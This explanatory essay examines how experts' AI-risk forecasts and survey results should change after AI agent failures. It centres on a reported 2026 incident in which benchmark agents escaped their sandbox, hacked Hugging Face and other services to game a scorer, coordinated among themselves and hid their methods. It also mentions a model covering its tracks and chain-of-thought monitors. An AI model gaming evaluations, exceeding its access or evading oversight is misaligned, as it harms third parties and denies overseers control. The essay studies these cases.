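Arguments that experts already know move them little. The tournament, the 2023 project and the most experienced part of the Harvard audience all suggest this, but none of them tested the effect of new measurements. The events of November 2026 did, and the experts who spoke up then changed their forecasts within days and said so emphatically. So it would be wrong to conclude that systematic evidence always moves experts less than personal experience does, or that it always works slowly.

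How much evidence surprises people seems to matter more than whether it describes a failure. They may not change their judgments after reading a report that confirms a familiar trend, or after seeing an agent delete a database for the tenth time. The METR report surprised forecasters who had expected rapid progress, and the break-in surprised the forum writer who had mocked the idea of an escape.

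However, much systematic evidence is not that surprising, and its effects are easy to miss. Suppose an expert starts with a 5% risk estimate and over two years reads ten independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. No single study would raise the estimate by more than about four percentage points, and the first would raise it by less than one. Together they would multiply the odds by about 6.2 and raise the estimate to about 25%. One dramatic failure with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise it from 5% to about 14% in an afternoon. The studies would have the larger effect, but the expert would probably remember the failure as what changed their mind.

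For this reason, public accounts probably exaggerate the role of both failures and startling findings. Experts rarely write a post to say that a tenth study has raised their estimate by three points. The comparison would be fairer if experts recorded their estimates at regular intervals.

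## Do repeated surveys of experts show a shift after failures?

Some researchers survey experts at regular intervals, including experts who never write about AI in public. These surveys would be the place to look for a widespread change in expert opinion after agent failures, but so far they can't show one, mainly because the answers were collected too early. The published results of the longest series end in 2023. The best current panel's latest published forecasts of an AI catastrophe date from about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

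### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In 2022, 738 authors from two conferences responded. In 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those it contacted.

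For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The table shows some of the results that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
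|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who wanted more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys, and respondents to the third expected human-level machines 13 years sooner, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was lower. This may be partly because the question already assumed such machines would exist, so learning that they might arrive sooner gave respondents less reason to change their answers. Support for safety research rose a lot between 2016 and 2022 while the median risk estimate stayed the same, so experts' views on what should be done can change even when their risk estimates don't.

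The median can also stay the same when many experts change their estimates, because people tend to give round numbers. Suppose 30 of 100 experts put the risk at 1%, 35 at 5% and 35 at 10%. After a failure, 14 move from 1% to 5% and another 14 from 5% to 10%. The median is still 5%, even though 28 experts have at least doubled their estimates.

Surveying the same experts repeatedly would show whether individuals changed their minds, but AI Impacts' published comparisons are between groups. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, which could be because people became less worried or because fewer worried people answered in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four added venues had similar opinions to the rest, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

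In *FAQ*, Grace suggests that people who worry about AI were probably keener to take part in the survey, but that there were too few of them to affect the results much. Among respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. Even those answers would predate the agent failures of 2025 and 2026.

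### How much the wording matters

In 2023, AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

| Question | Respondents | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause it? | 1,321 | 47% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 51% |
| Will future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 41% |

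Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Yet people asked about loss of control gave slightly higher answers. The difference of four percentage points could be chance, or naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. It still moved the median from 5% to 10%, because the share of people answering at least 10% passed one half. A median can therefore double when opinion changes only slightly, and it can also stay the same when opinion changes a lot.

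Wording affected forecasts of timing even more. Some respondents estimated how many years it would be until human-level machines had a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the probability that such machines would be feasible after fixed numbers of years, and their combined answer implied 34 years.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for such probabilities, because doing so treats researchers as having special access to the future and hides their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

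This is compatible with AI Impacts' median. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Answers to the two questions might also change differently after failures. An expert whose agent has just wiped a server may well name agents as their biggest worry without changing their estimate of extinction risk. Only 4% of the 2024 answers were about alignment and control, and another 4% were about performance problems such as invented facts. Asking the same question again would show whether agent failures have become a more common worry.

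### The same people, nine months apart

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament, began a panel that follows individuals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts (339 at launch) and the general public. Superforecasters also take part. The institute plans to run the panel, known as LEAP, for three years, according to its *Introducing LEAP*.

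In the first wave, in mid-2025, participants forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute repeated the question in Wave 8, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

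| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 15% (about 40 of 264 people) went up by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) went down by more than one. Surveying new people each time would have shown the small average rise but missed these larger individual changes in both directions.

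Several well-known failures happened between the two waves, including the deletion of Yue's inbox and the attack on Shambaugh. Responses on this scale don't show that these failures raised experts' risk estimates, because the scale measures how important AI will be rather than how dangerous. Electricity, for example, ranks high mostly because of the good it did. In Wave 8, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years.

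Superforecasters seldom run the AI systems that fail, yet their estimates shifted about twice as far as experts' did. This counts slightly against the idea that firsthand experience of failures caused the shift. But superforecasters started with lower estimates and had underestimated AI progress more, so they may just have been correcting for that.

Repeating a question is useful only if everyone understands it the same way, and the institute misinterpreted one in an early report. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the report presented one figure as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress. Experts had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert who is sure that progress will be slow might still answer 20%, expecting a fifth of colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected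 the report. If answers to such a question rose after a failure, experts might have changed only their view of their colleagues.

### Catastrophe forecasts from just before the break-in

In Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked participants for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Participants gave this probability both overall and assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the conditional medians, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the overall medians.

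| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are a good baseline. Participants gave them after a year of smaller agent failures but before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in. To see what changed, the institute would need to ask the same people again.

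The survey does not appear to have shown a shift yet. Wave 10 ran from June 16 to July 7, closing two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, it covered possible benefits of AI, such as longer lives and economic growth. No later wave seems to have come out by early December 2026.

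Comparing Wave 9 with a different survey would not fill the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The average for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. A reader who compared this with LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 might think that experts had become much less worried in half a year.

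But Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, or a loss of more than $100 billion, as catastrophic, while LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also reported averages rather than medians, and their participants could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons, so those revisions show the effect of argument rather than of any AI failure.

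Failures are more directly relevant to another LEAP question, which asked how likely it is that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Participants most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An expert who has just watched agents break into five services has an obvious reason to raise this estimate.

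The same expert could reasonably lower their estimate of a catastrophe. Some Wave 9 participants wrote that they expected warning events to bring protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. If the expert saw the break-in as such an event, and the slowdown campaign as the start of the response, their forecast might fall, as Kokotajlo's estimate of the danger did in July. The median could then stay at 2% because two real effects cancelled out.

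### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The first forecasts were a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. Because the 6% came from AI models and the 2% estimate in June came from experts, the difference doesn't show that the break-in tripled the risk estimate.

The comparison isn't valid because different forecasters answered each time, and the institute describes the two questions only as similar. AIRO published no forecasts from before July, so the dashboard can't show whether its models would also have forecast 6% in June.

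The headline number also depends heavily on which models the institute includes. It is the median of four models' forecasts for 2050, which range from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the three higher forecasts must each be at least 4.5%. Replacing any one of those three models with one that also forecast 1.5% would lower the headline number to between 3% and 4.5%. The institute picks the models by their scores on an index of AI capabilities, so the group will change as companies release new ones.

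Accurate forecasts of ordinary events don't guarantee good forecasts of unprecedented ones. AI models have caught up with superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) calls automated forecasting a "supplement to human elicitation."

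Researchers could still use AIRO to test how much published information about a failure changes a forecast. Each model does its own web research before it forecasts, so they could run the same model twice, once with access to pages about a new failure and once without. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much the information affects a system that has lost no data and has no company to defend. People who changed their estimates much more than the model did might be reacting to something besides the information. This would be a rough guide at best, because models learn from human writing and may have learned to overreact as people do.

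### Why a higher median wouldn't settle the question

If the institute repeats its catastrophe question and the median for 2050 has risen from 2% to 3%, the break-in could be the reason, but so could anything else that happened in between, including METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

Capabilities can change a lot even while a survey is open. When Wave 8 began on April 20, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert about 1.5 hours, by METR's measure. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which raised that figure to just over three hours. Experts and superforecasters had typically expected about 3.5 hours by the end of the year.

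The questions about slow and rapid progress offer a partial way around this. Take an invented expert who accepts the Wave 9 medians for 2050, which are 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and who ignores anything in between. The expert's overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each kind of progress is:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
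|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 9 | 25% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| After news of faster progress | 50% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| After a failure that makes powerful AI seem more dangerous | 25% | 9% | 1% | 3% |

The overall estimate rises to 3% in both cases. In the second row, the expert thinks rapid progress is more likely but no more dangerous than before. In the third, the expert thinks it is nearly twice as dangerous but no more likely. The institute could not tell these cases apart unless it repeated the conditional questions as well as the overall one.

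The separation would not be perfect. A break-in takes skill, so it could also convince people that progress is rapid. The METR report could also make rapid progress seem more dangerous by suggesting there will be less time to prepare. Changes in the conditional estimates would therefore show which kind of belief had changed, but would not prove what caused the change.

### A comparison that could isolate experience

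The risk estimates in these surveys are not broken down by whether an agent had ever failed the person answering. LEAP could add a question about this. Along with the catastrophe forecasts, the institute could ask whether an agent had done serious damage in the participant's own work since the last time. Suppose the average answers came out like this:

| Group | Risk estimate before | Risk estimate after | Implied likelihood ratio |
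|---|---|---|---|
| An agent did damage in their own work | 4% | 8% | 2.09 |
| No agent did | 4% | 6% | 1.53 |

Both groups saw the same new models and alarming headlines over the same months, so the second group's change estimates how much the first group would have changed anyway. Dividing 2.09 by 1.53 gives about 1.4, which is the extra effect of a firsthand failure. Without the second group, the whole doubling would have been attributed to the failure. This method is called difference-in-differences.

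This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the failure, which may be false. Heavy users of agents have more chances to see them fail, and they also see improvements sooner. The institute could reduce this problem by comparing people who had run agents about equally often. It would be better still to study faults that occur at random. If a company releases a faulty update to a random half of its customers, the two halves should otherwise be alike.

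The order of the questions also matters, because asking people about their worst experience with an agent just before asking for a risk estimate would remind them of it and might raise the estimate. The institute could ask half of the participants about the experience first and the other half for the estimate first. Among people who had experienced a failure, the difference between the two groups' average estimates would show how much of the failure's effect comes from being reminded of it.

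Field randomly assigned experts to read different passages about AI risk. A similar experiment could compare the effects of detailed records and systematic evidence. The next time investigators study an incident, they could show one group of experts the agents' logs before publication, give a second group a new set of failure rates, and give a third something unrelated to read. If everyone gave estimates in the same week, capability gains would affect all three groups equally. The experiment would test the effect of examining a failure directly, as Cotra did, although no participant would have lost anything.

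The institute may already have data for a simpler test of reported failures. The PocketOS database disappeared on April 24, four days after Wave 8 opened. Participants who answered shortly before the news had seen nearly the same AI progress as those who answered shortly after, so new capabilities would be unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups. Early respondents may differ from late ones in other ways, but both groups' answers from 2025 would help to check for that. Wave 8 asked about importance rather than catastrophe, so a failure that made news while a risk question was open would provide a better test.

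The hardest problem may be sample size. If one in ten of the 264 people in the Wave 8 comparison experienced a serious agent failure between two waves, the affected group would have only about 26 people, which is enough to detect a very large effect but probably not a moderate one like the 1.4 above. The institute could combine several waves, or recruit people who run agents every day and ask them about risk before anything goes wrong. It would also need to keep surveying people who stop using agents after a failure, since their estimates may have changed most.

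## How far should one failure move a risk estimate?

If the next survey finds that experts' catastrophe estimates have jumped, we can't tell from the size of the jump whether the experts overreacted. Two experts can see the same failure, weigh it the same way and still change their estimates by very different amounts.

### Two experts and one breakout

Suppose a worried expert gives an 80% probability to the hypothesis that AI agents will break out of their tests when doing so raises their score, and a skeptic gives it 20%. Both think a public breakout in the coming year has a 60% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 3% chance if it is false, since a rare fault could still let an agent out. The likelihood ratio of a breakout is therefore 60/3, or 20.

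Both experts also think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Then a breakout happens.

| | Worried expert | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, before | 80% | 20% |
| Hypothesis, after | 99% | 83% |
| Catastrophe, before | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| Catastrophe, after | 9.9% | 8.5% |

The skeptic starts with odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies them by 20, which gives 5 to 1, or 83%. The skeptic's new estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 83% of 10% plus 17% of 1%, or about 8.5%.

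The skeptic's estimate of catastrophe has tripled, while the worried expert's has risen by less than two percentage points. Both changes are right, given where each person started. The worried expert's estimate could not rise much, because even complete certainty about the hypothesis would have raised it only to 10%.

A year without a breakout would have lowered the worried expert's belief in the hypothesis from 80% to about 62%, and the skeptic's from 20% to about 9%.

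A second, independent breakout that was equally strong evidence would raise the skeptic's probability to 99% for the hypothesis and 9.9% for catastrophe. After the first large jump, further breakouts of the same kind can raise these estimates only slightly. Someone whose estimate rises as much after the fifth breakout as after the first is probably reacting to something other than the evidence, unless the fifth revealed something new.

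The example also shows a problem with measuring people's reactions by the likelihood ratios they imply. The skeptic's odds of catastrophe rose by a factor of 3.2 and the worried expert's by a factor of 1.2, although both gave the breakout the same weight. A researcher comparing only those two figures might wrongly conclude that the skeptic had overreacted. The comparison works only between people who began with similar beliefs.

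### A test for bias

A failure is equally strong evidence about an agent's risk whoever it happens to, apart from any extra detail that person learns. Experts can therefore check themselves for bias by imagining that the failure happened to a colleague, chosen at random before anyone ran the agent, and that they read the colleague's full log. If their estimate would have moved less in that case, the extra movement came from suffering the loss themselves.

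The imaginary colleague has to be chosen at random, because a stranger in the news is a poor comparison. Suppose an expert wants to know whether an agent destroys data in 1 of every 100 sessions or 1 of every 10,000. The chance of at least one disaster in the expert's own first 50 sessions is 39.5% at the higher rate and 0.5% at the lower, so a disaster in those sessions favors the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of about 79. But if the public has run a million sessions, someone will almost certainly have lost data at either rate, so a headline about one such loss has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

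An expert who ignored a dozen headlines about agent failures but changed their mind after experiencing one failure themselves may have reasoned well. They pass the test because a random colleague's failure would also have had a ratio of 79.

The difference between seeing a failure and reading about it mostly disappears when the question is whether such a failure can happen at all. Someone who thought no agent could escape a well-built test should change their mind as much after a reliable report of an escape as after one in their own laboratory.

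Bias can also make people react too little. Companies have an obvious reason to blame their own failures on unusual circumstances. OpenAI's technical report describes the Hugging Face break-in as misaligned behavior "in an outlier scenario," produced by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. One can test for this bias by asking whether OpenAI's staff would have accepted that description of another company's agents.

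There is some reason to doubt that the Hugging Face incident was a rare coincidence. Any event looks like one if described in enough detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that agents first got unauthorized internet access on May 26, and that after staff rebuilt the software agents had been exploiting, agents had found a new way out by July 8.

### Alexander: it was predictable

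Altman's reaction puzzled Scott Alexander, who called the breakout "the world's most predictable thing." In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, he describes the attack as the natural result of two things people already knew, that AIs had cheated on benchmarks for years and that they had recently become at least as good at hacking as the best humans. If he is right, anyone whose risk estimate changed a lot after the breakout had a poor estimate before it.

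Toner (2026) takes the same view in her headline, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. Helen Toner runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

There was also plenty of evidence before July 21, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. One day earlier, according to the notes to Redwood Research's *The OpenAI HuggingFace incident*, OpenAI had disclosed a different escape, in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted a proposed change to a public software project. In April, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had published a post called "Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me."

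A surprising event doesn't by itself prove that an estimate was poor. In the worked example, the worried expert gave a breakout that year a 49% chance and the skeptic gave it 14%, or about one in seven. The breakout is evidence that the worried expert is the better forecaster, but the likelihood ratio is only about 3.4, and a single event the other way could cancel it.

A critic would need either a record of many similar misses or evidence that the skeptic should have considered but didn't to show that the 20% was a bad estimate. Alexander has a good case that people who follow AI for a living overlooked such evidence. The case is weaker against a specialist in another field, who had no particular reason to know how often models cheat on benchmarks.

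Alexander's position is consistent with this arithmetic. He thought it had been only "(just barely) plausible" that AI would not go rogue and try to hack people. If that means he gave the hypothesis a probability of about 95%, the breakout would raise it to 99.7%, and a catastrophe estimate calculated as in the example would rise by less than half a percentage point.

His criticism is also about the past. An expert who ignored good evidence until July should have had a higher estimate in June, but that is no reason to keep it low in August. Keeping it low to look consistent would be a second mistake, and more experts may make it if they expect ridicule for changing their minds.

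### Cowen: the harm was limited

Tyler Cowen found the limited damage reassuring. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten with three comparisons. A patient with early cancer notices only a mild cough. The first bomb to fall on Pearl Harbor hits an empty part of a ship. The outermost cloud of a hurricane brings light rain. In each case the danger turns out to be real, and the mildness of its first sign is not reassuring.

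Limited harm can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how likely that outcome was under each competing view. Suppose an expert accepts that agents break out but is undecided, at 50%, about whether breakouts will usually become very destructive as agents improve. If a mild first breakout is 70% likely assuming they will and 95% likely assuming they won't, then seeing one lowers the expert's estimate from 50% to 42%.

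Someone who had expected the first breakout to be a disaster, and had given a mild one only a 30% chance, should lower their risk estimate much further, to 24%. Cowen's argument is strong against that person but weak against Alexander, who expects the first agents that break out to be the least capable.

Alexander's comparisons assume that we know how the danger develops, which a skeptic would dispute in the case of AI. Doctors know how cancer progresses because they have seen many patients, and everyone in 1941 knew what bombs do, but no one has seen an AI catastrophe. Alexander can fairly say that people know how much harm hacking does and that AI keeps getting better at it, so his reply works well for the risk of damaging cyberattacks. It works less well for extinction, because the later steps that would lead there are themselves in question.

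The reason the damage was small also matters to the risk estimate. The agents were mostly trying to learn how a scorer worked, so they had no reason to destroy anything. Limited damage is less reassuring when an agent could have caused great harm but had no reason to than when it tried to and failed.

Some of the agents' behavior is better evidence for optimism than the size of the damage. OpenAI found that some agents read about the attack and refused to join, and one called it "clearly unethical." When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering. A few agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

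These scruples did not always last. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Reading this should make an expert slightly less worried if they had assumed that agents have no scruples at all, and more worried if they had relied on those scruples.

### Shlegeris: it may reveal little about alignment training

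Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, disagreed with many people he knew who were saying the incident showed that current alignment techniques don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied any alignment training to some of the models involved, in which case their behavior could not show that such training fails. He also wasn't sure that the training would have prevented the attack. He worried that people concerned about misalignment would overclaim and "look foolish when more evidence comes out."

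An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose models without alignment training would break out in a test like this 60% of the time. Trained models would also break out 60% of the time if the training is useless, but 10% of the time if it works. An expert thinks there is a 50% chance that it works.

| What the expert knows about the model | Likelihood ratio for "the training is useless" | New probability |
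|---|---|---|
| It had alignment training | 6 | 86% |
| There is a 70% chance that it had none | 1.33 | 57% |
| It had none | 1 | 50% |

The middle row was roughly the right one when Shlegeris wrote. Alexander pointed out that OpenAI had said only that the models lacked the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, so the rest was a guess.

OpenAI's August reports partly supported the guess. An internal research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI says research workloads often lack the safety filters and "model training" used for released products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, and the test measured the effect of those instructions and software rather than of training.

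However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released a version of it to the public. Its agents ran with reduced safeguards but presumably had more alignment training than the research model. One of them copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. What these agents did is better evidence about alignment training than the much larger attack they were part of.

Cal Newport goes further than Shlegeris in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* He argues that systems built for this benchmark are supposed to get around internet restrictions and break into servers, so there was no rogue agent and the problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. If he is right, a breakout was likely whether or not agents in general break out to raise their scores, so its likelihood ratio might be closer to 2 than to 20.

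With a ratio of 2, the example skeptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 2.8% to 4.0%, instead of to 8.5%. The worried expert's would rise from 8.2% to 9.0%, instead of to 9.9%. So the dispute over the ratio matters much more for the skeptic's estimate than for the worried expert's.

But a ratio as low as 2 is hard to defend. Alexander notes that the benchmark's instructions were to use only the intended method. One agent described attacking a third party with a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. A system simply doing its job would have had no reason to hide its methods from the scorer.

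Other objections don't lower the ratio. After Platformer covered the attack, readers objected that an AI has no intentions of its own, and that this one had only imitated hacker stories in its training data. Either could be true. But an explanation weakens the evidence only if it makes a breakout likely even when the hypothesis is false. If hacker stories cause agents to break out, agents trained on the same stories will probably keep doing so, which would make the hypothesis true.

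Shlegeris's point is about one belief, and the same event can be strong evidence about another. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to an outage in July didn't know how significant this was. An expert could keep the same opinion of alignment training and still become much less confident in how AI companies handle warnings.

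### One case, many reports

A single breakout is an existence proof, meaning it shows that something is possible. Alexander uses the term for an earlier case in which researchers read the internal activity of an Anthropic model that had come across the answers to a test, and found it working out how to cover its tracks. That case disproved the claim that AIs never know they are breaking the rules.

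METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving deception as well as overreach. METR adds new incidents as it finds them but has no matching count of sessions without such incidents, so the collection can't show how often agents act this way.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents, which lets people study them in aggregate. METR now wants AI companies to track their incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

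Ajeya Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark in the Hugging Face case. About 700 joined the attack, so the rate of joining was probably a few percent at most.

It was also concentrated in tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These were 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had. An expert's worry should increase more for agents stuck on impossible tasks than for agents in general.

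For someone estimating how often agents break out, the 700 attackers count as much closer to one event than to 700, because they shared discoveries and gave one another orders. Most of them might not have attacked if the first few had not. A better second data point is that agents rebuilt their message board after staff unknowingly wiped it, although the same model was responsible both times.

News coverage makes it easy to count the same failure more than once. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 12 reports of the single incident at Hugging Face. A reader who multiplied the odds by only 1.5 for each report would raise them about 130-fold. A later report should change the estimate only as far as its new information justifies. Most of the articles that repeated OpenAI's first announcement contained no new information, though the August investigations contained a great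 deal.

Which failures become known depends on what companies disclose as well as on how often failures happen. Hugging Face published its account of the attack before OpenAI realized that its own agents were involved. Alexander asks whether OpenAI confessed only because law enforcement was investigating, and if so, how many similar cases have stayed secret.

Suppose outsiders hear about 90% of the failures that hit another company and 5% of those that stay inside the developer's own systems. If nine external failures and five internal ones are public, the true numbers would be about 10 and 100. Someone relying on the public list would conclude that most failures hit other companies, when about ten times as many stay inside the developer's systems.

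Even a thorough investigation may cover only part of a case. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19, so the public has only the company's account of that incident.

The share of failures that get reported also changes over time. After a famous failure, companies search their records, reporters ask more questions and employees are quicker to speak up, so more cases may be reported even if agents are behaving no worse than before. Reports may later decline as public interest fades. An expert who bases their risk estimate on the number of news stories would become more worried and then less worried without learning anything about agents.

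### From small harms to catastrophe

The worked example assumed that a catastrophe has a 10% chance if agents break out whenever it pays. An expert might get to 10% by multiplying the probabilities of three further steps:

- Agents gain lasting control of computers that their developer can't switch off (40%).
- People fail to stop them in time (50%).
- The agents then cause a catastrophe (50%).

The Hugging Face agents did not complete the first step. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) stresses that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. The model's files stayed on OpenAI's computers, and the company could shut the model down. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's similar distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped its servers and is evading human control.

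The incident is more informative about the second step. More than a week passed between the agents' first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and the day OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. If this led the worried expert to raise the second probability from 50% to 60%, the 10% would become 12%, and their overall estimate would rise from 9.9% to 11.9%. So an expert who was already sure that agents break out can still have a good reason to change their estimate, if they learned something from the failure about what happens next.

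Other people can accept everything about the breakout and barely change their estimate of catastrophe. A second skeptic might think that a catastrophe has a 2% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. After the breakout, this skeptic is as convinced as the first that agents break out, but their estimate of catastrophe rises only from 1.2% to 1.8%. The two skeptics disagree about steps that no one has observed, so more breakouts of the same kind won't settle their disagreement.

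Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that the usual way to test a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, which is not much use for a forecast of human extinction. He sees an advantage in also forecasting smaller losses, as the Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasters do, because people can observe such losses, which "might well tell us something about larger risks."

Seismologists can use many small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones will come, because each step up in magnitude is about ten times rarer than the one before. No one knows whether harms from AI follow a similar pattern. Small attacks are a useful guide to catastrophe if a catastrophe would just be a bigger version of the Hugging Face attack. But it might instead require abilities that agents don't have yet, such as keeping themselves running against their developer's wishes. In that case,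 even a complete record of small attacks would be little help in predicting when agents will gain those abilities.

Forecasts about small losses can at least show whose reasoning to trust. A forecaster who does well on a hundred questions about cyberattacks and financial damage deserves more confidence than one whose forecasts have never been tested, though perhaps not much more on a question as different as extinction.

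### The case for vividness

A vivid failure can be useful even if it leads people to overestimate a risk, because it can make them act on what they already believed.

Suppose a monitoring system costs $1 million a year and would prevent a failure that costs $50 million. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of that failure is above 2%. A manager who puts the chance at 5% should already have bought it but has been busy with other things. Then an agent wrecks a colleague's project, the manager raises the estimate to 15%, and the company buys the system. The new estimate may be three times too high, but the purchase was already justified at 5%.

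If the system cost $5 million a year, it would be worth buying only if the risk were above 10%, and the same fright would lead the manager to waste money on a precaution that only the exaggerated estimate justifies. A vivid failure helps only when the precaution was already worth taking.

OpenAI's response looks more like the first case, because it didn't need to change its opinion of monitoring to use it more widely. Before the attack, the company had invested heavily in automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used them on many training runs but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires them for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

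Governments had also heard the arguments. Kahn and Forlini (2026) write in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that people often dismissed years of warnings about such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist. Some security experts had come to think that only a "Three Mile Island for AI," named after the 1979 American nuclear accident, would pressure lawmakers enough to act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, doubted that the break-in would lead to regulation by itself, but thought it might in combination with earlier shocks, such as the discovery that Anthropic's Mythos model could find weaknesses in most digital infrastructure.

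Alexander finds some hope in this. He writes that most people won't accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives, but that they then start paying attention, which gives the world "a few extra chances." He doesn't expect this to work with a real superintelligence, which would understand the value of a warning and avoid giving one.

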